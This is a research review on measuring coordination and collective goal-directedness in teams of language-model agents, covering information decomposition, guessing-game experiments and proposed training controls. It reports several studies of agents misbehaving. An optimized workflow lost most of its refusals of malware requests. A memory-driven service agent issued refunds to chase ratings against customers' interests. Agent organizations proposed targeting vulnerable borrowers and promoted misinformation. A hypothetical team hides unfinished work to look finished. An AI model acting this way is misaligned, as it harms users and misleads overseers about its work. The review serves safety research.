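*Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) compares the sources to a pair of eyes. We can still see colour with either eye closed, so information about colour is redundant. Some information about depth comes only from combining the two views, so it is synergistic.

The data give us three quantities (the information from each source and from both together), but the formula has four unknowns, so we have to define one of them, and the definition affects the answer. Suppose a program ships only if two reviewers both approve it, and each independently approves half the time. Their votes together carry 0.81 bits about whether it ships, and each alone carries 0.31. A common definition of redundancy is the smaller of the two single-source amounts, which leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. In *Claims of emergence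 in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) analyze the same logic with a definition that counts as synergy only what we could learn about the outcome without learning anything about either individual vote, and get 0.31 bits. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026) reviews the many competing definitions. Riedl and Rosas say that no definition is best for every purpose, because some of the properties researchers want are incompatible.

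The coders who choose libraries by coin toss do not coordinate. Their synergy comes entirely from the rule that the libraries must match. If they coordinated and always matched, the outcome would never vary, so its entropy would be zero and no coder's behaviour could carry information about it. Tests of coordination therefore usually follow a group over time and measure how well its present state predicts its next one.

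### Ten agents guess a number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Christoph Riedl ran such tests on language models playing a game that other researchers had designed for people. In each round, every agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, and they aren't told one another's numbers or the size of the group. Their only feedback is whether the sum was too high or too low.

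An agent playing alone could find the number by binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time. Ten agents who all do this get stuck. If the target is 187, they all guess 25 (a sum of 250, too high), then 12 (120, too low), 18 (180, too low), 21 (210, too high) and 19 (190, too high), and no whole number lies between 18 and 19. To win, some agents have to guess a different number from the others, such as three guessing 18 and seven guessing 19.

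Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends binary search. The persona prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The theory-of-mind prompt includes the persona and a request to consider what the others might guess and adjust to complement them.

### Three tests and two shuffles

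Riedl recorded each guess as its distance from an equal share of the target, then reduced every distance to "high" or "low" to have enough data for each combination. The group's error $V$ is the sum of its guesses minus the target, also reduced to "high" or "low".

The first test, *emergence capacity*, applies PID to two agents at a time:

$$I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t};\;X_{i,t+1},X_{j,t+1}) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_i + \text{Un}_j + \text{Syn}$$

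Here $X_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s guess in round $t$. A pair's score is the synergy term, which is the information about the pair's next guesses that their current guesses carry together but neither carries alone. A group's score is the median over its pairs.

The second test, the *practical criterion*, asks whether the group's error predicts its own next value better than the agents do separately:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

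The third, the *coalition test*, measures how much three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error, and how much of this the best pair among them misses:

$$I_3 = I(X_{i,t},X_{j,t},X_{k,t};V_{t+1}), \qquad G_3 = I_3 - \max I_2$$

With only a few rounds of data, chance patterns inflate all these estimates. Riedl therefore compared each score with scores from shuffled copies of the same game. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. This preserves each round's sum but removes any structure that depends on who made which guess, because no agent keeps a consistent role. The other leaves each guess with its agent but rearranges short blocks of rounds, which breaks the link between one move and the next. This also disrupts each agent's own habits over time, so Riedl first removed the agents' individual trends. In the main analysis, a group's corrected score is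 its real score minus the median score of the copies with rearranged blocks.

### What the groups did

On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups beat their shuffled versions at the usual 5% threshold, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from the groups taken together, whose scores were significantly above zero with all three prompts. It was strongest for the plain prompt (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶) and weakest for the theory-of-mind prompt (p = 0.02). The median corrected score was 0.07 bits, for a signal with an entropy of about one bit.

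Emergence capacity was easier to detect in single groups. It was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups.

The coalition test ranked the prompts differently. In the theory-of-mind groups, three agents' guesses together helped predict the group's next error ($I_3$ was positive, p ≈ 10⁻¹⁴), while in the plain and persona groups $I_3$ was indistinguishable from zero. $G_3$ was about zero in the theory-of-mind groups, so the third agent added nothing to the best pair. Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind agents aligned with the group's overall signal and did not form more complex combinations. These agents also had the most distinct individual habits, such as consistently guessing lower than the others. One wrote that "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely" in case others guessed 9 or 10.

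The theory-of-mind prompt changed how the agents played, but win rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts. The synergy results also depend on the analysis. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, the plain and persona groups still showed emergence capacity after he removed time trends, but the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.99). When he instead removed what simulated binary searchers would have done, only the theory-of-mind groups showed it (p = 0.025). The second comparison is more relevant to coordination, because identical agents following the same feedback can produce patterns over time without adapting to one another. Still, the result needs replication because it reverses with the choice of baseline.

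Riedl also examined whether synergy helps a group win. This is hard to test because winning groups stop playing, which gives them less time to develop synergy. So he used only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for groups that had already finished. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each increased the benefit of the other by about 27%. A further analysis suggested that the theory-of-mind prompt helped groups win by raising synergy, but the estimate was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

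He then repeated the game with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt:

| Model | Wins: plain | Wins: persona | Wins: theory of mind | Prompts that passed the practical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | Plain |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | All three |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | Persona, theory of mind |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | Persona, theory of mind |

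The smallest model mostly swung between too high and too low. When one number was too low and the next too high, Qwen3 often kept reconsidering because it could not settle how the other agents' guesses might have changed. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat its last guess when this happened, so Qwen3's results aren't strictly comparable with the others. All of these models are now old, and the study used only one game.

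### Why a swarm of copies scores badly

The practical criterion belongs to a family of measures that subtract the information in the parts from the information in the whole. Suppose a group's next state depends on whether two agents differ. Each agent alone carries 0 bits about that next state and the two together carry 1, so the score is 1 − 0 = +1. If the agents are instead exact copies, and each one's state fully determines the group's next state, then each carries 1 bit alone and the two together still carry only 1, so the score is 1 − 2 = −1.

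The subtraction counts the same bit twice. With ten copies, it counts the bit ten times, and the score is −9. Ten agents unrelated to one another and to the group's next state would score 0, so a perfectly unified group can score lower than a group of unrelated agents.

Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, show that this happens in practice. They simulated flocks of ten birds and varied how strongly the birds avoided each other. A rigid flock, circling tightly, scored −1.39, while a looser one scored 0.63 and one that moved almost at random scored 0.34. Sas and colleagues then added back the information that all the birds share, once for each extra time the formula had subtracted it:

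$$\Psi_{\text{corrected}} = \Psi + (n-1)\,I_{\text{shared by all}}$$

The correction raised the rigid flock's score to 0.66 and the average score for real schools of ten fish from −0.01 to 0.98. But it doesn't settle which group is most unified. The looser flock still led with 0.78 after this first correction, and the rigid flock came out ahead only when Sas and colleagues also corrected for information shared by smaller subgroups.

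The correction raises the score of ten exact copies from −9 to −9 + 9 = 0, which is also the score of ten unrelated agents. This is reasonable for a measure of synergy, since copies have none, but it means the corrected score can't distinguish copies from unrelated agents. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to report the redundancy, which is one bit for the copies and zero for the unrelated agents.

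The same problem occurs in written text. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, measured how well the premises in student essays predict the claims they support. The average whole-minus-parts score was −0.34 for claims with two premises, −0.87 with three and −1.41 with four. A workflow search that adds agents with overlapping knowledge could lower a team's score in the same way, even if the agents coordinate as well as before.

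This makes a falling score ambiguous for optimized teams. Joint training might teach the four coding agents to divide the work better, which would raise synergy, or to aim for fast code in the same way, which would raise redundancy and could push the score below zero. Either change could make the team act more like one agent. Riedl and Rosas list shared rewards among the things that should increase synergy, but they cite no experiment for this, and elsewhere in the same table they say that identical agents produce only redundancy. Training a team of copies of one model with different roles could increase either synergy or redundancy.

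### Coordination without a goal

Synergy is evidence that a system's parts are connected, but many connected systems have no goal. Mediano and colleagues describe tests on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple fixed rule. Some patterns hold together as they move across the grid, and the type of pattern predicts what happens next better than the individual cells do. These patterns pass the test for emergence, although nothing on the grid has a goal. Riedl's plain groups likewise had synergy over time but little alignment with the target.

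Riedl and Rosas propose a narrower criterion, under which a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to the task. For the coding team, the target could be the program's speed instead of the agents' next messages. This excludes patterns unrelated to speed, such as two coders taking turns using the same greeting. Meeting the criterion still doesn't show that speed is the team's goal. If the coders' halves are each fast alone but slow when combined, the two halves together also carry synergistic information about speed. To show that speed is the goal, the researcher needs one of the goal-specific measures and has to test whether the team still produces fast programs when it meets an obstacle.

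Partial information decomposition (PID) is most useful alongside a measure of goal-directedness. Suppose the goal of speed predicts the team's decisions much better at the tenth checkpoint than at the first. The goal score would rise, but it wouldn't show how the agents' roles had changed. PID can help with that. If most of the information about speed has become unique to the manager, the manager has probably taken over the work. If the information is redundant, the agents may all be following the same plan. If it is synergistic, the result depends on how their contributions combine.

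### What the theory leaves to the researcher

In an October 2026 paper, Riedl and Rosas argue for PID as a common standard for claims of emergence in AI, but they also say that the theory leaves researchers to choose the parts, the target, the time interval and the definition of redundancy. Researchers should justify these choices and repeat the analysis with different ones.

The choice of parts can determine whether there is any synergy. In the library example, the two coders' picks carry one bit of synergy. In a similar case, Mediano and colleagues redefine the parts so that one is whether the picks match and the other is the first pick. The first of these parts then carries the whole bit alone, so the synergy disappears. They consider this a strength, because a theory of parts and wholes should depend on what the parts are. A researcher comparing checkpoints therefore has to define the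 parts the same way at each one.

The number of terms in a PID grows quickly with group size, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four, and Riedl and Rosas consider the full calculation infeasible for six or more. For larger groups, researchers have to analyze pairs or triplets of agents, or use a single summary score. Analyzing only pairs can miss coordination among three or more agents.

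Riedl and Rosas also warn that a negative score on the practical criterion is inconclusive because of the redundancy problem, and that a positive score may reflect the group signal rather than synergy if the subtracted terms are close to zero. For example, the number of finished tickets predicts its own next value well because tickets stay finished, but no agent's current action predicts that value well. Such a score can also reflect real synergy, since the subtracted terms are also zero when the next state depends on whether two agents differ. Researchers should check that they can calculate the group signal from the agents' current actions, without a memory of earlier rounds.

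Riedl and Rosas rank evidence of synergy in five levels: detecting it, locating it, identifying its cause, controlling it, and predicting new results. They judge that Riedl's game reached control, because changing the prompt changed the coordination, but they offer only a conjecture for prediction. The closest precedent for following synergy through training is *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), which tracks synergy between attention heads, components inside a single language model, over the training of Pythia-1B. A study of optimized teams could track synergy between agents in the same way.

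### What to record from a real workflow

Riedl's agents produced one number per round, whereas the coding team produces tickets, code and comments of any length. A researcher could sort this text into a few states. Jiang and Peng (2026), in *Beyond Final Outcomes*, split agents' outputs into single claims and track which ones other agents share, extend or drop. For the coding team, one such claim could be that the server is slow, and the researcher could record whether each coder's work assumes it. In Jiang and Peng's 40 news-writing cases, agents who repeatedly pooled their work converged but covered less material. Convergence alone is therefore hard to interpret, and *Towards a Science of Collective AI* cautions that falling variety in agents' messages may mean real consensus or lost information.

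Goodall and colleagues avoid sorting text by using a language model to estimate how predictable each message is. Their semantic transfer entropy measures how much the messages of a source $Y$ help predict what a target $X$ writes next:

$$\text{STE}_{Y \to X} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(X \mid X^-,Y^-,Z^-) - \log_2 p(X \mid X^-,Z^-)\right]$$

$X^-$ and $Y^-$ are their earlier messages and $Z^-$ is everyone else's. In 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity, the persuader's messages contributed 1.70 bits per token to predicting the other person's replies, while the other person's messages contributed 0.05 to predicting the persuader's. The model that makes the estimates can be separate from the agents, so this would work on transcripts from commercial models. The researcher needs complete transcripts, with the sender, recipients and time of every message, and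 a record of what each agent had read before it replied. According to *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), a joint prediction can fail because the message format lost information, the sender left out relevant evidence, or the recipient misused the evidence, which is a reason to keep the record of what each agent had read.

Transcripts show that a message helps predict a reply, but not that the recipient used its content. To test that, the researcher has to save the run's state before each message arrives, then replay the next step with a different message. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) did this with agents that pass each other internal activity instead of text. On a set of maths problems, the sender's message raised one model's accuracy by 15 percentage points over no message. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so less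 than half of the gain came from the content. The researchers also tried messages the recipient had generated itself, to see whether a second agent was needed. The same replacements would work for text. If the reviewer in the coding team does equally well with comments from another request, its success is poor evidence that it coordinates with the coders.

Researchers need to compare runs of different lengths at points they share, such as the first draft, the first review and the decision to ship. Riedl compared only the early stages, which keeps quick successes from having less data than long failures, but researchers still have to account for runs that end before the cut-off. They also need many repeated runs, because the number of combinations to count grows quickly with the number of agents. Two agents with two states each give 16 combinations of current and next joint states, and ten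 such agents have 1,024 joint states even before researchers add a target.

Changing membership is harder to handle, because the tests depend on agent 3 being the same agent throughout. In a system like Agent Swarm, the third sub-agent might search the web in one run and check sums in the next. The researcher could treat roles as the parts instead, but would then need to log when each agent started and stopped, its instructions, its model version and its role. They should shuffle guesses or messages only among agents with the same role, and compare scores only between runs with the same roles active. Otherwise, if optimization adds a second reviewer, the score could change even though the original four agents work together as before.

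## What have experiments on optimized and organized agents found so far?

The experiment that comes closest to testing the hypothesis measured safety instead of goals. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves, for example by training on their own solutions or keeping notes on past tasks. They looked for harmful side effects of this process, which they call misevolution. One of their experiments used the workflow search program AFlow to improve the agents.

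### A workflow search that led to more malware

AFlow started its search from a single-step workflow in which the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answers a programming problem. It ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval problems, and Shao and colleagues kept the workflow that scored best on the HumanEval test set. Accuracy on a validation set rose from 81.6% to 93.3%.

They then gave both workflows the 160 requests in the RedCode-Gen benchmark, which are for malicious programs such as viruses, spyware and ransomware. GPT-4o scored each reply for harm from 0 to 10, and a score of 0 counted as a refusal. The original workflow refused 58 requests (36.3%) and the optimized one refused 9 (5.6%). The attack success rate, the share of requests that got the system to produce harmful code, rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

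The winning workflow looks harmless. It prompts the model for three independent solutions, and a final step is instructed to pick the most consistent one. Shao and colleagues found that this step could favour a more detailed solution instead, and more detailed malware is often more harmful. In their example, the final step chose an attempt with the full code for communicating with an attacker's server over one that only printed a message pretending to do so.

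A system can lose most of its refusals without any part of it aiming at something new. If each of three attempts independently had a 36.3% chance of refusing, and the final step passed on a refusal only when all three attempts refused, the system would refuse 0.363³ of the requests, or 4.8%. This is close to the measured 5.6%, but probably partly by luck, because the attempts were unlikely to be independent. The researchers ran the model at a temperature of 0.1, at which it tends to repeat itself, so its three attempts at the same request would often agree.

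Shao and colleagues tried to fix the workflow by instructing its final step to avoid unsafe solutions, but refusals rose only to 13.1% and attack success fell only to 77.5%. The small effect is not very surprising, because the final step picks one of three solutions and can do little when all three are harmful.

The difference between the two workflows is too large to come from chance variation among 160 requests. It is less clear whether another search would produce the same difference. The researchers report one search and no repeats, although they averaged over three runs in one of their other experiments. AFlow picks its starting points partly at random, so a second search might have produced a workflow that tests or revises a single answer, with a different effect on refusals. The starting refusal rate also depends on the setup. In a separate experiment on agents with memory, the same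 model refused 46.3% of the RedCode-Gen requests before it had any memories, ten percentage points more than AFlow's one-step workflow.

The experiment does not show that the optimized system acquired a goal. The harmful aim comes from the user, and the researchers did not test whether the system would write malware unasked. MEG scores on these requests could mislead a careless analyst. Suppose the analyst treats each request as a choice between refusing and complying, and proposes that the system's goal is to give users the code they ask for. The first workflow complies 64% of the time and the last 94%, so MEG for this goal rises from 0.06 to 0.69 bits per request. But complying is the best action for this goal on all 160 requests, so a system that merely discards refusals could get the same score as one that pursues the goal. Telling the two apart would require requests where serving the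 user means doing something else first, such as asking for a missing detail.

### Gradual and sudden changes

The AFlow experiment tested only the first and last workflows, so it doesn't show when the refusals disappeared. Shao and colleagues tracked two other systems over time, but both were single agents.

In one experiment, researchers trained two small Qwen models with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding tasks and learns by solving them. They trained each model for 200 steps and tested it every 10 steps on the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. The share of safe responses drifted down over the whole run, even though the coding tasks contained nothing harmful.

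In the other experiment, a customer service agent stored its past conversations and the ratings customers gave it. The researchers tested it on 10 queries every 10 rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. Ten queries is a small test, but the logs make the explanation convincing. If the researchers had compared only the first and last rounds, they would not have seen that the drop was sudden, which was a clue to its cause.

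The service agent also comes closer to showing a goal than the malware workflow does. In a related test, the researchers gave agents hand-written memories in which refunds nearly always earned top ratings. When a customer then asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a full refund for the customer's latest order. This response makes sense if the agent was seeking high ratings, but not if it was trying to answer the customer. The researchers ran 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had earned high ratings, against someone's real interests, in 39 cases, and GPT-5 did so in 14. No model did so without the memories.

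Even here, agents did not always follow the ratings. When a user wrote that they had been shot in the chest, Claude Sonnet 4 told them to go to an emergency room, despite memories in which such advice had earned low ratings. The researchers wrote the success rates into the memories, so we don't know how often agents would form such a goal from their own experience. Each case had only one agent, so the results don't show whether several agents would come to share such a goal.

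### Organizations compared with single agents

Shen and colleagues compared a team with a single agent, not an early version of a team with a later one. Ten of their 12 tasks ask for a consultancy proposal, each based on conduct that a US federal agency has punished companies for. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers include poorer households and certain minority communities, who often refinance or pay late fees. The other two ask for software: a news recommender and a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis.

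Each result gets a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the proposals, other language models assign the ethics score using a checklist adapted from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For the software, the ethics score depends on how much misinformation the recommender promotes or how many sepsis cases the program misses.

On the bank task, a single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target vulnerable customers and proposed fairer loans and financial education. It scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics on the original scale of 1 to 7. An organization of agents running the same model proposed targeting areas with household incomes below $45,000. Some of its agents raised ethical concerns, but in the proposal these resulted only in a plan for documents that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. The organization scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for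 ethics.

Refusals, which get top marks for ethics, account for about a fifth of the gap between organizations and single agents. Across the ten proposals, single agents led by 2.92 points on the seven-point scale, and by 2.27 when Shen and colleagues left out every refusal. The gap also doesn't depend on automated grading. People who didn't know which system had written each proposal rated 74 of them, giving the single agents an average of 0.72 and the organizations 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models. Only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how closely the raters would have agreed.

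The researchers tried to make the comparison fair by giving the single consultant a list of the organization's roles, asking it to simulate a discussion among them, and allowing the single coder more iterations.

They also generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, and varied the hierarchy, the roles, who could email whom, and how many of the agents were told to ignore ethics, from none to all. The instruction to ignore ethics affected the scores more than the other features, which made little difference. Some organizations had the best trade-offs, meaning that no other organization did better on one score without doing worse on the other. In all of these, either every agent had the instruction or none did.

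This result gives the hypothesis some indirect support. If mixing the two kinds of agent only averaged their effects, we would expect some mixed organizations to have the best scores for their level of compromise. None did, which suggests that conflicting aims lowered both of the organization's scores. A search guided by the final result would tend to remove such conflicts, but Shen and colleagues did not run one. They wrote the prompts by hand, although they call this part of their study "Prompt-Optimizing".

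### Newer models and other companies' models

To see whether a better-behaved model makes a better-behaved organization, Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5 and fitted the equation

$$\text{score} = \alpha + \beta_1 M + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 MN$$

$M$ is 1 for an organization and 0 for a single agent, and $N$ is 1 for the newer model and 0 for the older one. $\alpha$ is the score of a single agent with the older model, which the researchers let vary between the consultancy tasks. The gap between an organization and a single agent is $\beta_1$ with the older model and $\beta_1 + \beta_3$ with the newer one. The gaps were:

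| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

On the consultancy and sepsis tasks, where the newer model nearly closed the ethics gap, the organization also lost most of its business advantage, while the single agent's scores barely changed. Shen and colleagues conclude that on these tasks the newer model specifically affects whatever makes organizations behave differently.

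A simpler possibility is that Opus 4.5 is more cautious in general than the older model. The ethics score can't go above 1, and on the sepsis task the single agent was already close to that limit with the older model. With Opus 4.5 its scores clustered around 1.0, and its average rose by only 0.024, so most of any general improvement would have to appear in the organization. On the news task, where the single agent had room to improve, its score and the organization's both rose by 0.213. This is what we would expect if the newer model were more cautious in general, though it doesn't rule out a specific effect on organizations.

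Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps about as large as those of Opus 4.1, but the GPT models did not. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in an organization. GPT-5-mini was much less effective in an organization, because its agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly. Since OpenAI didn't train these models on Anthropic's principles, the researchers also graded them against OpenAI's own published specification. They report differences in only some scenarios, such as 1.4 points on the bank task (p = 0.03) and 0.3 points on a company valuation (p = 0.01). Neither difference would be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing ten scenarios.

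### Harm without a shared goal

Shen and colleagues blame the low ethics scores on lost constraints and poor coordination, neither of which requires a shared goal. One run of the news task shows how this can happen. The client wanted at least 5 million views from 50 recommended articles, with less than 5% misinformation. One agent wrote documentation promising to minimize misinformation. Another wrote the ranking code, which gave each article the priority

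$$0.7 \times \text{misinformation score} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence}$$

and recommended the articles with the highest priority. As a result, 88% of the recommendations were misinformation, compared with 20% for the single agent in the corresponding run. The organization got 4.1 million views and the single agent 2.7 million, because the researchers had assigned higher view counts to false articles.

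The code doesn't fit a goal of getting views regardless of accuracy, although someone who saw only these results might conclude that the organization had that goal. A team that wanted views would rank articles by expected views, but the formula contains no estimate of views. The formula would make more sense for choosing which articles a fact-checker should look at first, and perhaps the coder had something like that in mind. If the researchers had given the false articles fewer views, the same code would have produced a recommender that did badly on both views and accuracy.

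The consultancies whose agents cut objectors out of their emails are harder to interpret. On the behavioural view of agency, excluding objectors might make the organization more like a single agent that pursues profit, even if no agent intended to silence anyone. A researcher could test this by making the lawful plan the more profitable one. An organization that pursues profit should then switch to the lawful plan, while one that has only overlooked a constraint might choose either. Shen and colleagues didn't run such a test, so their explanation is plausible, but the study can't rule out a collective goal.

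Their results also don't show that organizations are more consistent than single agents. With Opus 4.1, the most common approach to the news task appeared in 37 of 50 runs by organizations and 30 of 50 by single agents. On the sepsis task, the counts were 16 for organizations and 24 for single agents. These counts are only weak evidence about coherence, because an organization can use different methods to pursue the same goal.

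### Agents that neglect their roles

In *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "misalignment" to describe agents that follow generic habits from their training instead of the role the workflow gives them. The title is easy to misread because "agentic misalignment" elsewhere refers to models that act as insider threats to the organizations that use them.

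In Ye and colleagues' theory, each agent has to use its prompt and the messages it receives to infer what its role requires. It starts with expectations from training, which are much the same for every role. If the prompts don't separate the roles clearly, a coder and a reviewer end up with similar beliefs about what to do. Ye and colleagues state that if those beliefs differ by at most $\delta$, the agents choose different actions with probability at most $\delta$. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1 and both agents read a slow program that the coder should improve and the reviewer should return. They would do the same thing at least 90% of the time, and whenever they did, at least one of them would be wrong.

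This bound seems too strong for agents that always take the action they think best, as the agents in the theory do. If a coder is 51% sure that it should improve the program and a reviewer is 49% sure, their beliefs are almost identical, but they can act differently every time. The general idea is still reasonable, since agents with vague roles often behave alike.

Ye and colleagues used CaptainAgent, a program that creates a team and assigns its roles for each task. They trained a small language model to read the transcript of a run, name the agent and the step that caused a failure, and suggest a correction. They then gave these comments to the team. With GPT-4o, the team's accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose from 23.3% (7 problems) to 40.0% (12 problems). Trying again without comments did not help, and comments from GPT-4o itself raised accuracy only to 30.0%.

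The paper reports the benefit as a 7.1-point reduction in "decisive errors", meaning mistakes without which the run would have succeeded. This figure is just the average gain in accuracy over four benchmarks, and AIME24 accounts for more than half of it. The paper gives two values for the accuracy on one of the other benchmarks, 35.0 and 31.2, and with the lower one the average gain would be 6.1 points. The comments seem to help, but these results don't measure whether the team pursues a goal. The small model is not very reliable at explaining failures. On a separate benchmark, it identified the right agent 61% of the time and the right step 33% of the time when given the whole transcript at once.

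Misalignment in this sense could make a team look more coherent. Suppose all four coding agents ignore their roles and try to make the program look finished. The coders hide unfinished features, the reviewer approves their work, and the manager delivers the program. The team does its job badly, but a single goal predicts what every member does. If better prompts restored the roles, the team's accuracy would rise, but its behavior would fit that goal less well.

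Agents can also follow their roles too strictly. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "goal drift", in which a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall task. Its example is a verifier that accepts only answers beyond doubt. Such an agent performs its role very consistently, but the team may never finish. In the coding team, this would be a reviewer that keeps returning a good program over trivial faults. A researcher who counted departures from assigned roles would find many in the team that only tries to look finished and few in the team with the strict reviewer. Yet a shared goal explains the first team's behaviour better.

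### What has not been measured

Searches up to October 2026 found no study that measures collective goal-directedness at successive checkpoints, either for teams of language models or for cooperative reinforcement learning, where agents learn from a shared reward. Such a study may exist under another name, since researchers have no settled term for the property. The evidence found so far doesn't show whether optimizing a multi-agent system makes it behave more like one agent.

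Several studies have addressed part of this question. Zarov and colleagues compared checkpoints of a jointly trained organization. Their stag hunt measured whether agents would rely on one another, but not how well a single goal predicted the organization's behaviour. Jørgensen and colleagues have a measure of collective agency, and they note that the earlier formal work on agency they review, including MEG, defines only individual agents. Their experiment compared voting rules and had no stages of optimization.

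*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a measure of emergence predicts the final reward that reinforcement learning agents earn. As the agents learn, the measured patterns also shift in directions that match the reward on most tasks. These results are encouraging for tracking a similar measure during optimization. However, the patterns are in the agents' internal representations, and a team's shared goal may not appear in any single member's representations. Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes of a single language model, and they list other training regimes among the extensions their work still needs.

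The guessing-game experiment in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* comes closer to workflow search because it changed the agents' prompts and measured the effect on the group. Riedl and Rosas suggest that the instruction to think about the other agents moved groups from a chaotic state to a stable one. A workflow search could in principle find such an instruction. But win rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts, so a search that scored prompts only by wins would have had little basis for keeping it.

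## Which baselines and controls would show that optimization caused the rise?

Suppose a researcher trains the coding team jointly, measures it at six checkpoints, and finds that its coherence score rises from 0.40 to 0.62. The shared reward is only one possible cause. Each agent may have become better at its own job, the trained team may use more computation per request, or training of any kind may make a language model's behavior more regular. To rule out each of the other explanations, the researcher needs a baseline, which is a comparison system that lacks the feature being tested.

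Nobody has run the design proposed below, and its coherence scores are invented, but most of its parts have precedents in research on performance.

### Five arms and six comparisons

An arm is one version of the system that the experiment follows. The main arm is the coding team, trained jointly on the grade of the final program. Each comparison removes one rival explanation:

| Compared with | Rival explanation it removes |
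|---|---|
| The starting team | The team was this coherent before training |
| One agent, trained on the same grade with at least as much compute | This training makes even a lone agent more coherent by the same amount |
| A fixed ensemble of untrained agents with at least as many calls | Extra attempts and a rule for combining them make the results more regular |
| The same team, trained on random rewards | Training makes habits more regular whatever it rewards |
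| The same agents, trained separately on role rewards | The members got better at their own jobs |
| Teams mixed from different joint-training runs | The agents carry the goal individually and don't depend on conventions private to one run |

The experiment needs five arms: joint training, separate training, random rewards, the single agent and the ensemble. The starting team doesn't need a separate arm because it is the first checkpoint of the jointly trained team, and the mixed teams don't need one because they reuse agents already trained in the main arm.

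The researcher can use normalized MEG as the main score. It measures how much better than chance one shared goal predicts a fixed list of decisions. Every arm has to face the same decisions, such as which library to use, whether to rewrite slow code and when to deliver, and in the single-agent arm one agent makes all of them.

In the separate arm, each agent trains alongside frozen copies of the starting team, and its reward depends only on its own job, not on the final program. The manager is rewarded for tickets that cover the whole request, each coder for a half that passes its own tests, and the reviewer for returning the programs that actually have faults.

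### How much of the rise comes from training together

Suppose joint training moves the score from 0.40 to 0.62 and separate training moves it from 0.40 to 0.55. The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two gains:

$$(0.62 - 0.40) - (0.55 - 0.40) = 0.07$$

Of the total rise of 0.22, 0.15 would have occurred even if no agent had been rewarded for the team's result. The remaining 0.07 is attributable to training the agents jointly. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints of the main arm would have overstated the effect of joint training by a factor of about three.

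The 0.07 still combines the effects of two changes, because the jointly trained agents had a different reward and also learned alongside teammates who were learning too. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) separated the second change from the first in simulated robots. In one condition, a robot's partner learned from their shared experience, and in the other, the partner learned just as much but from experience in a parallel copy of the world. Similarly, an extra condition for the coding team could train all four agents together while rewarding each only for its own job. Any gain over separate training would then come from learning alongside teammates who are also learning.

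The single agent is a yardstick as well as a control. If its score rises from 0.58 to 0.66 under the same training, we would expect a rise of 0.08 without any teammates. Meanwhile, the team's gap from a real single agent has shrunk from 0.18 to 0.04, which is close to the literal meaning of the hypothesis.

Research on performance gives little idea of how much joint and separate training will differ. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models jointly in three workflows on maths and programming problems, and compared them with a single model that was trained alone and then put in every role. The single model matched or beat the jointly trained team in two workflows, one that combines three answers and one in which an orchestrator plans for three workers. The jointly trained team did better only in the third, where an evaluator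 could send answers back to the generator that wrote them, and only when each role had its own weights. In that case the evaluator learned to return unfinished answers and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn, which the model trained alone did not learn to do.

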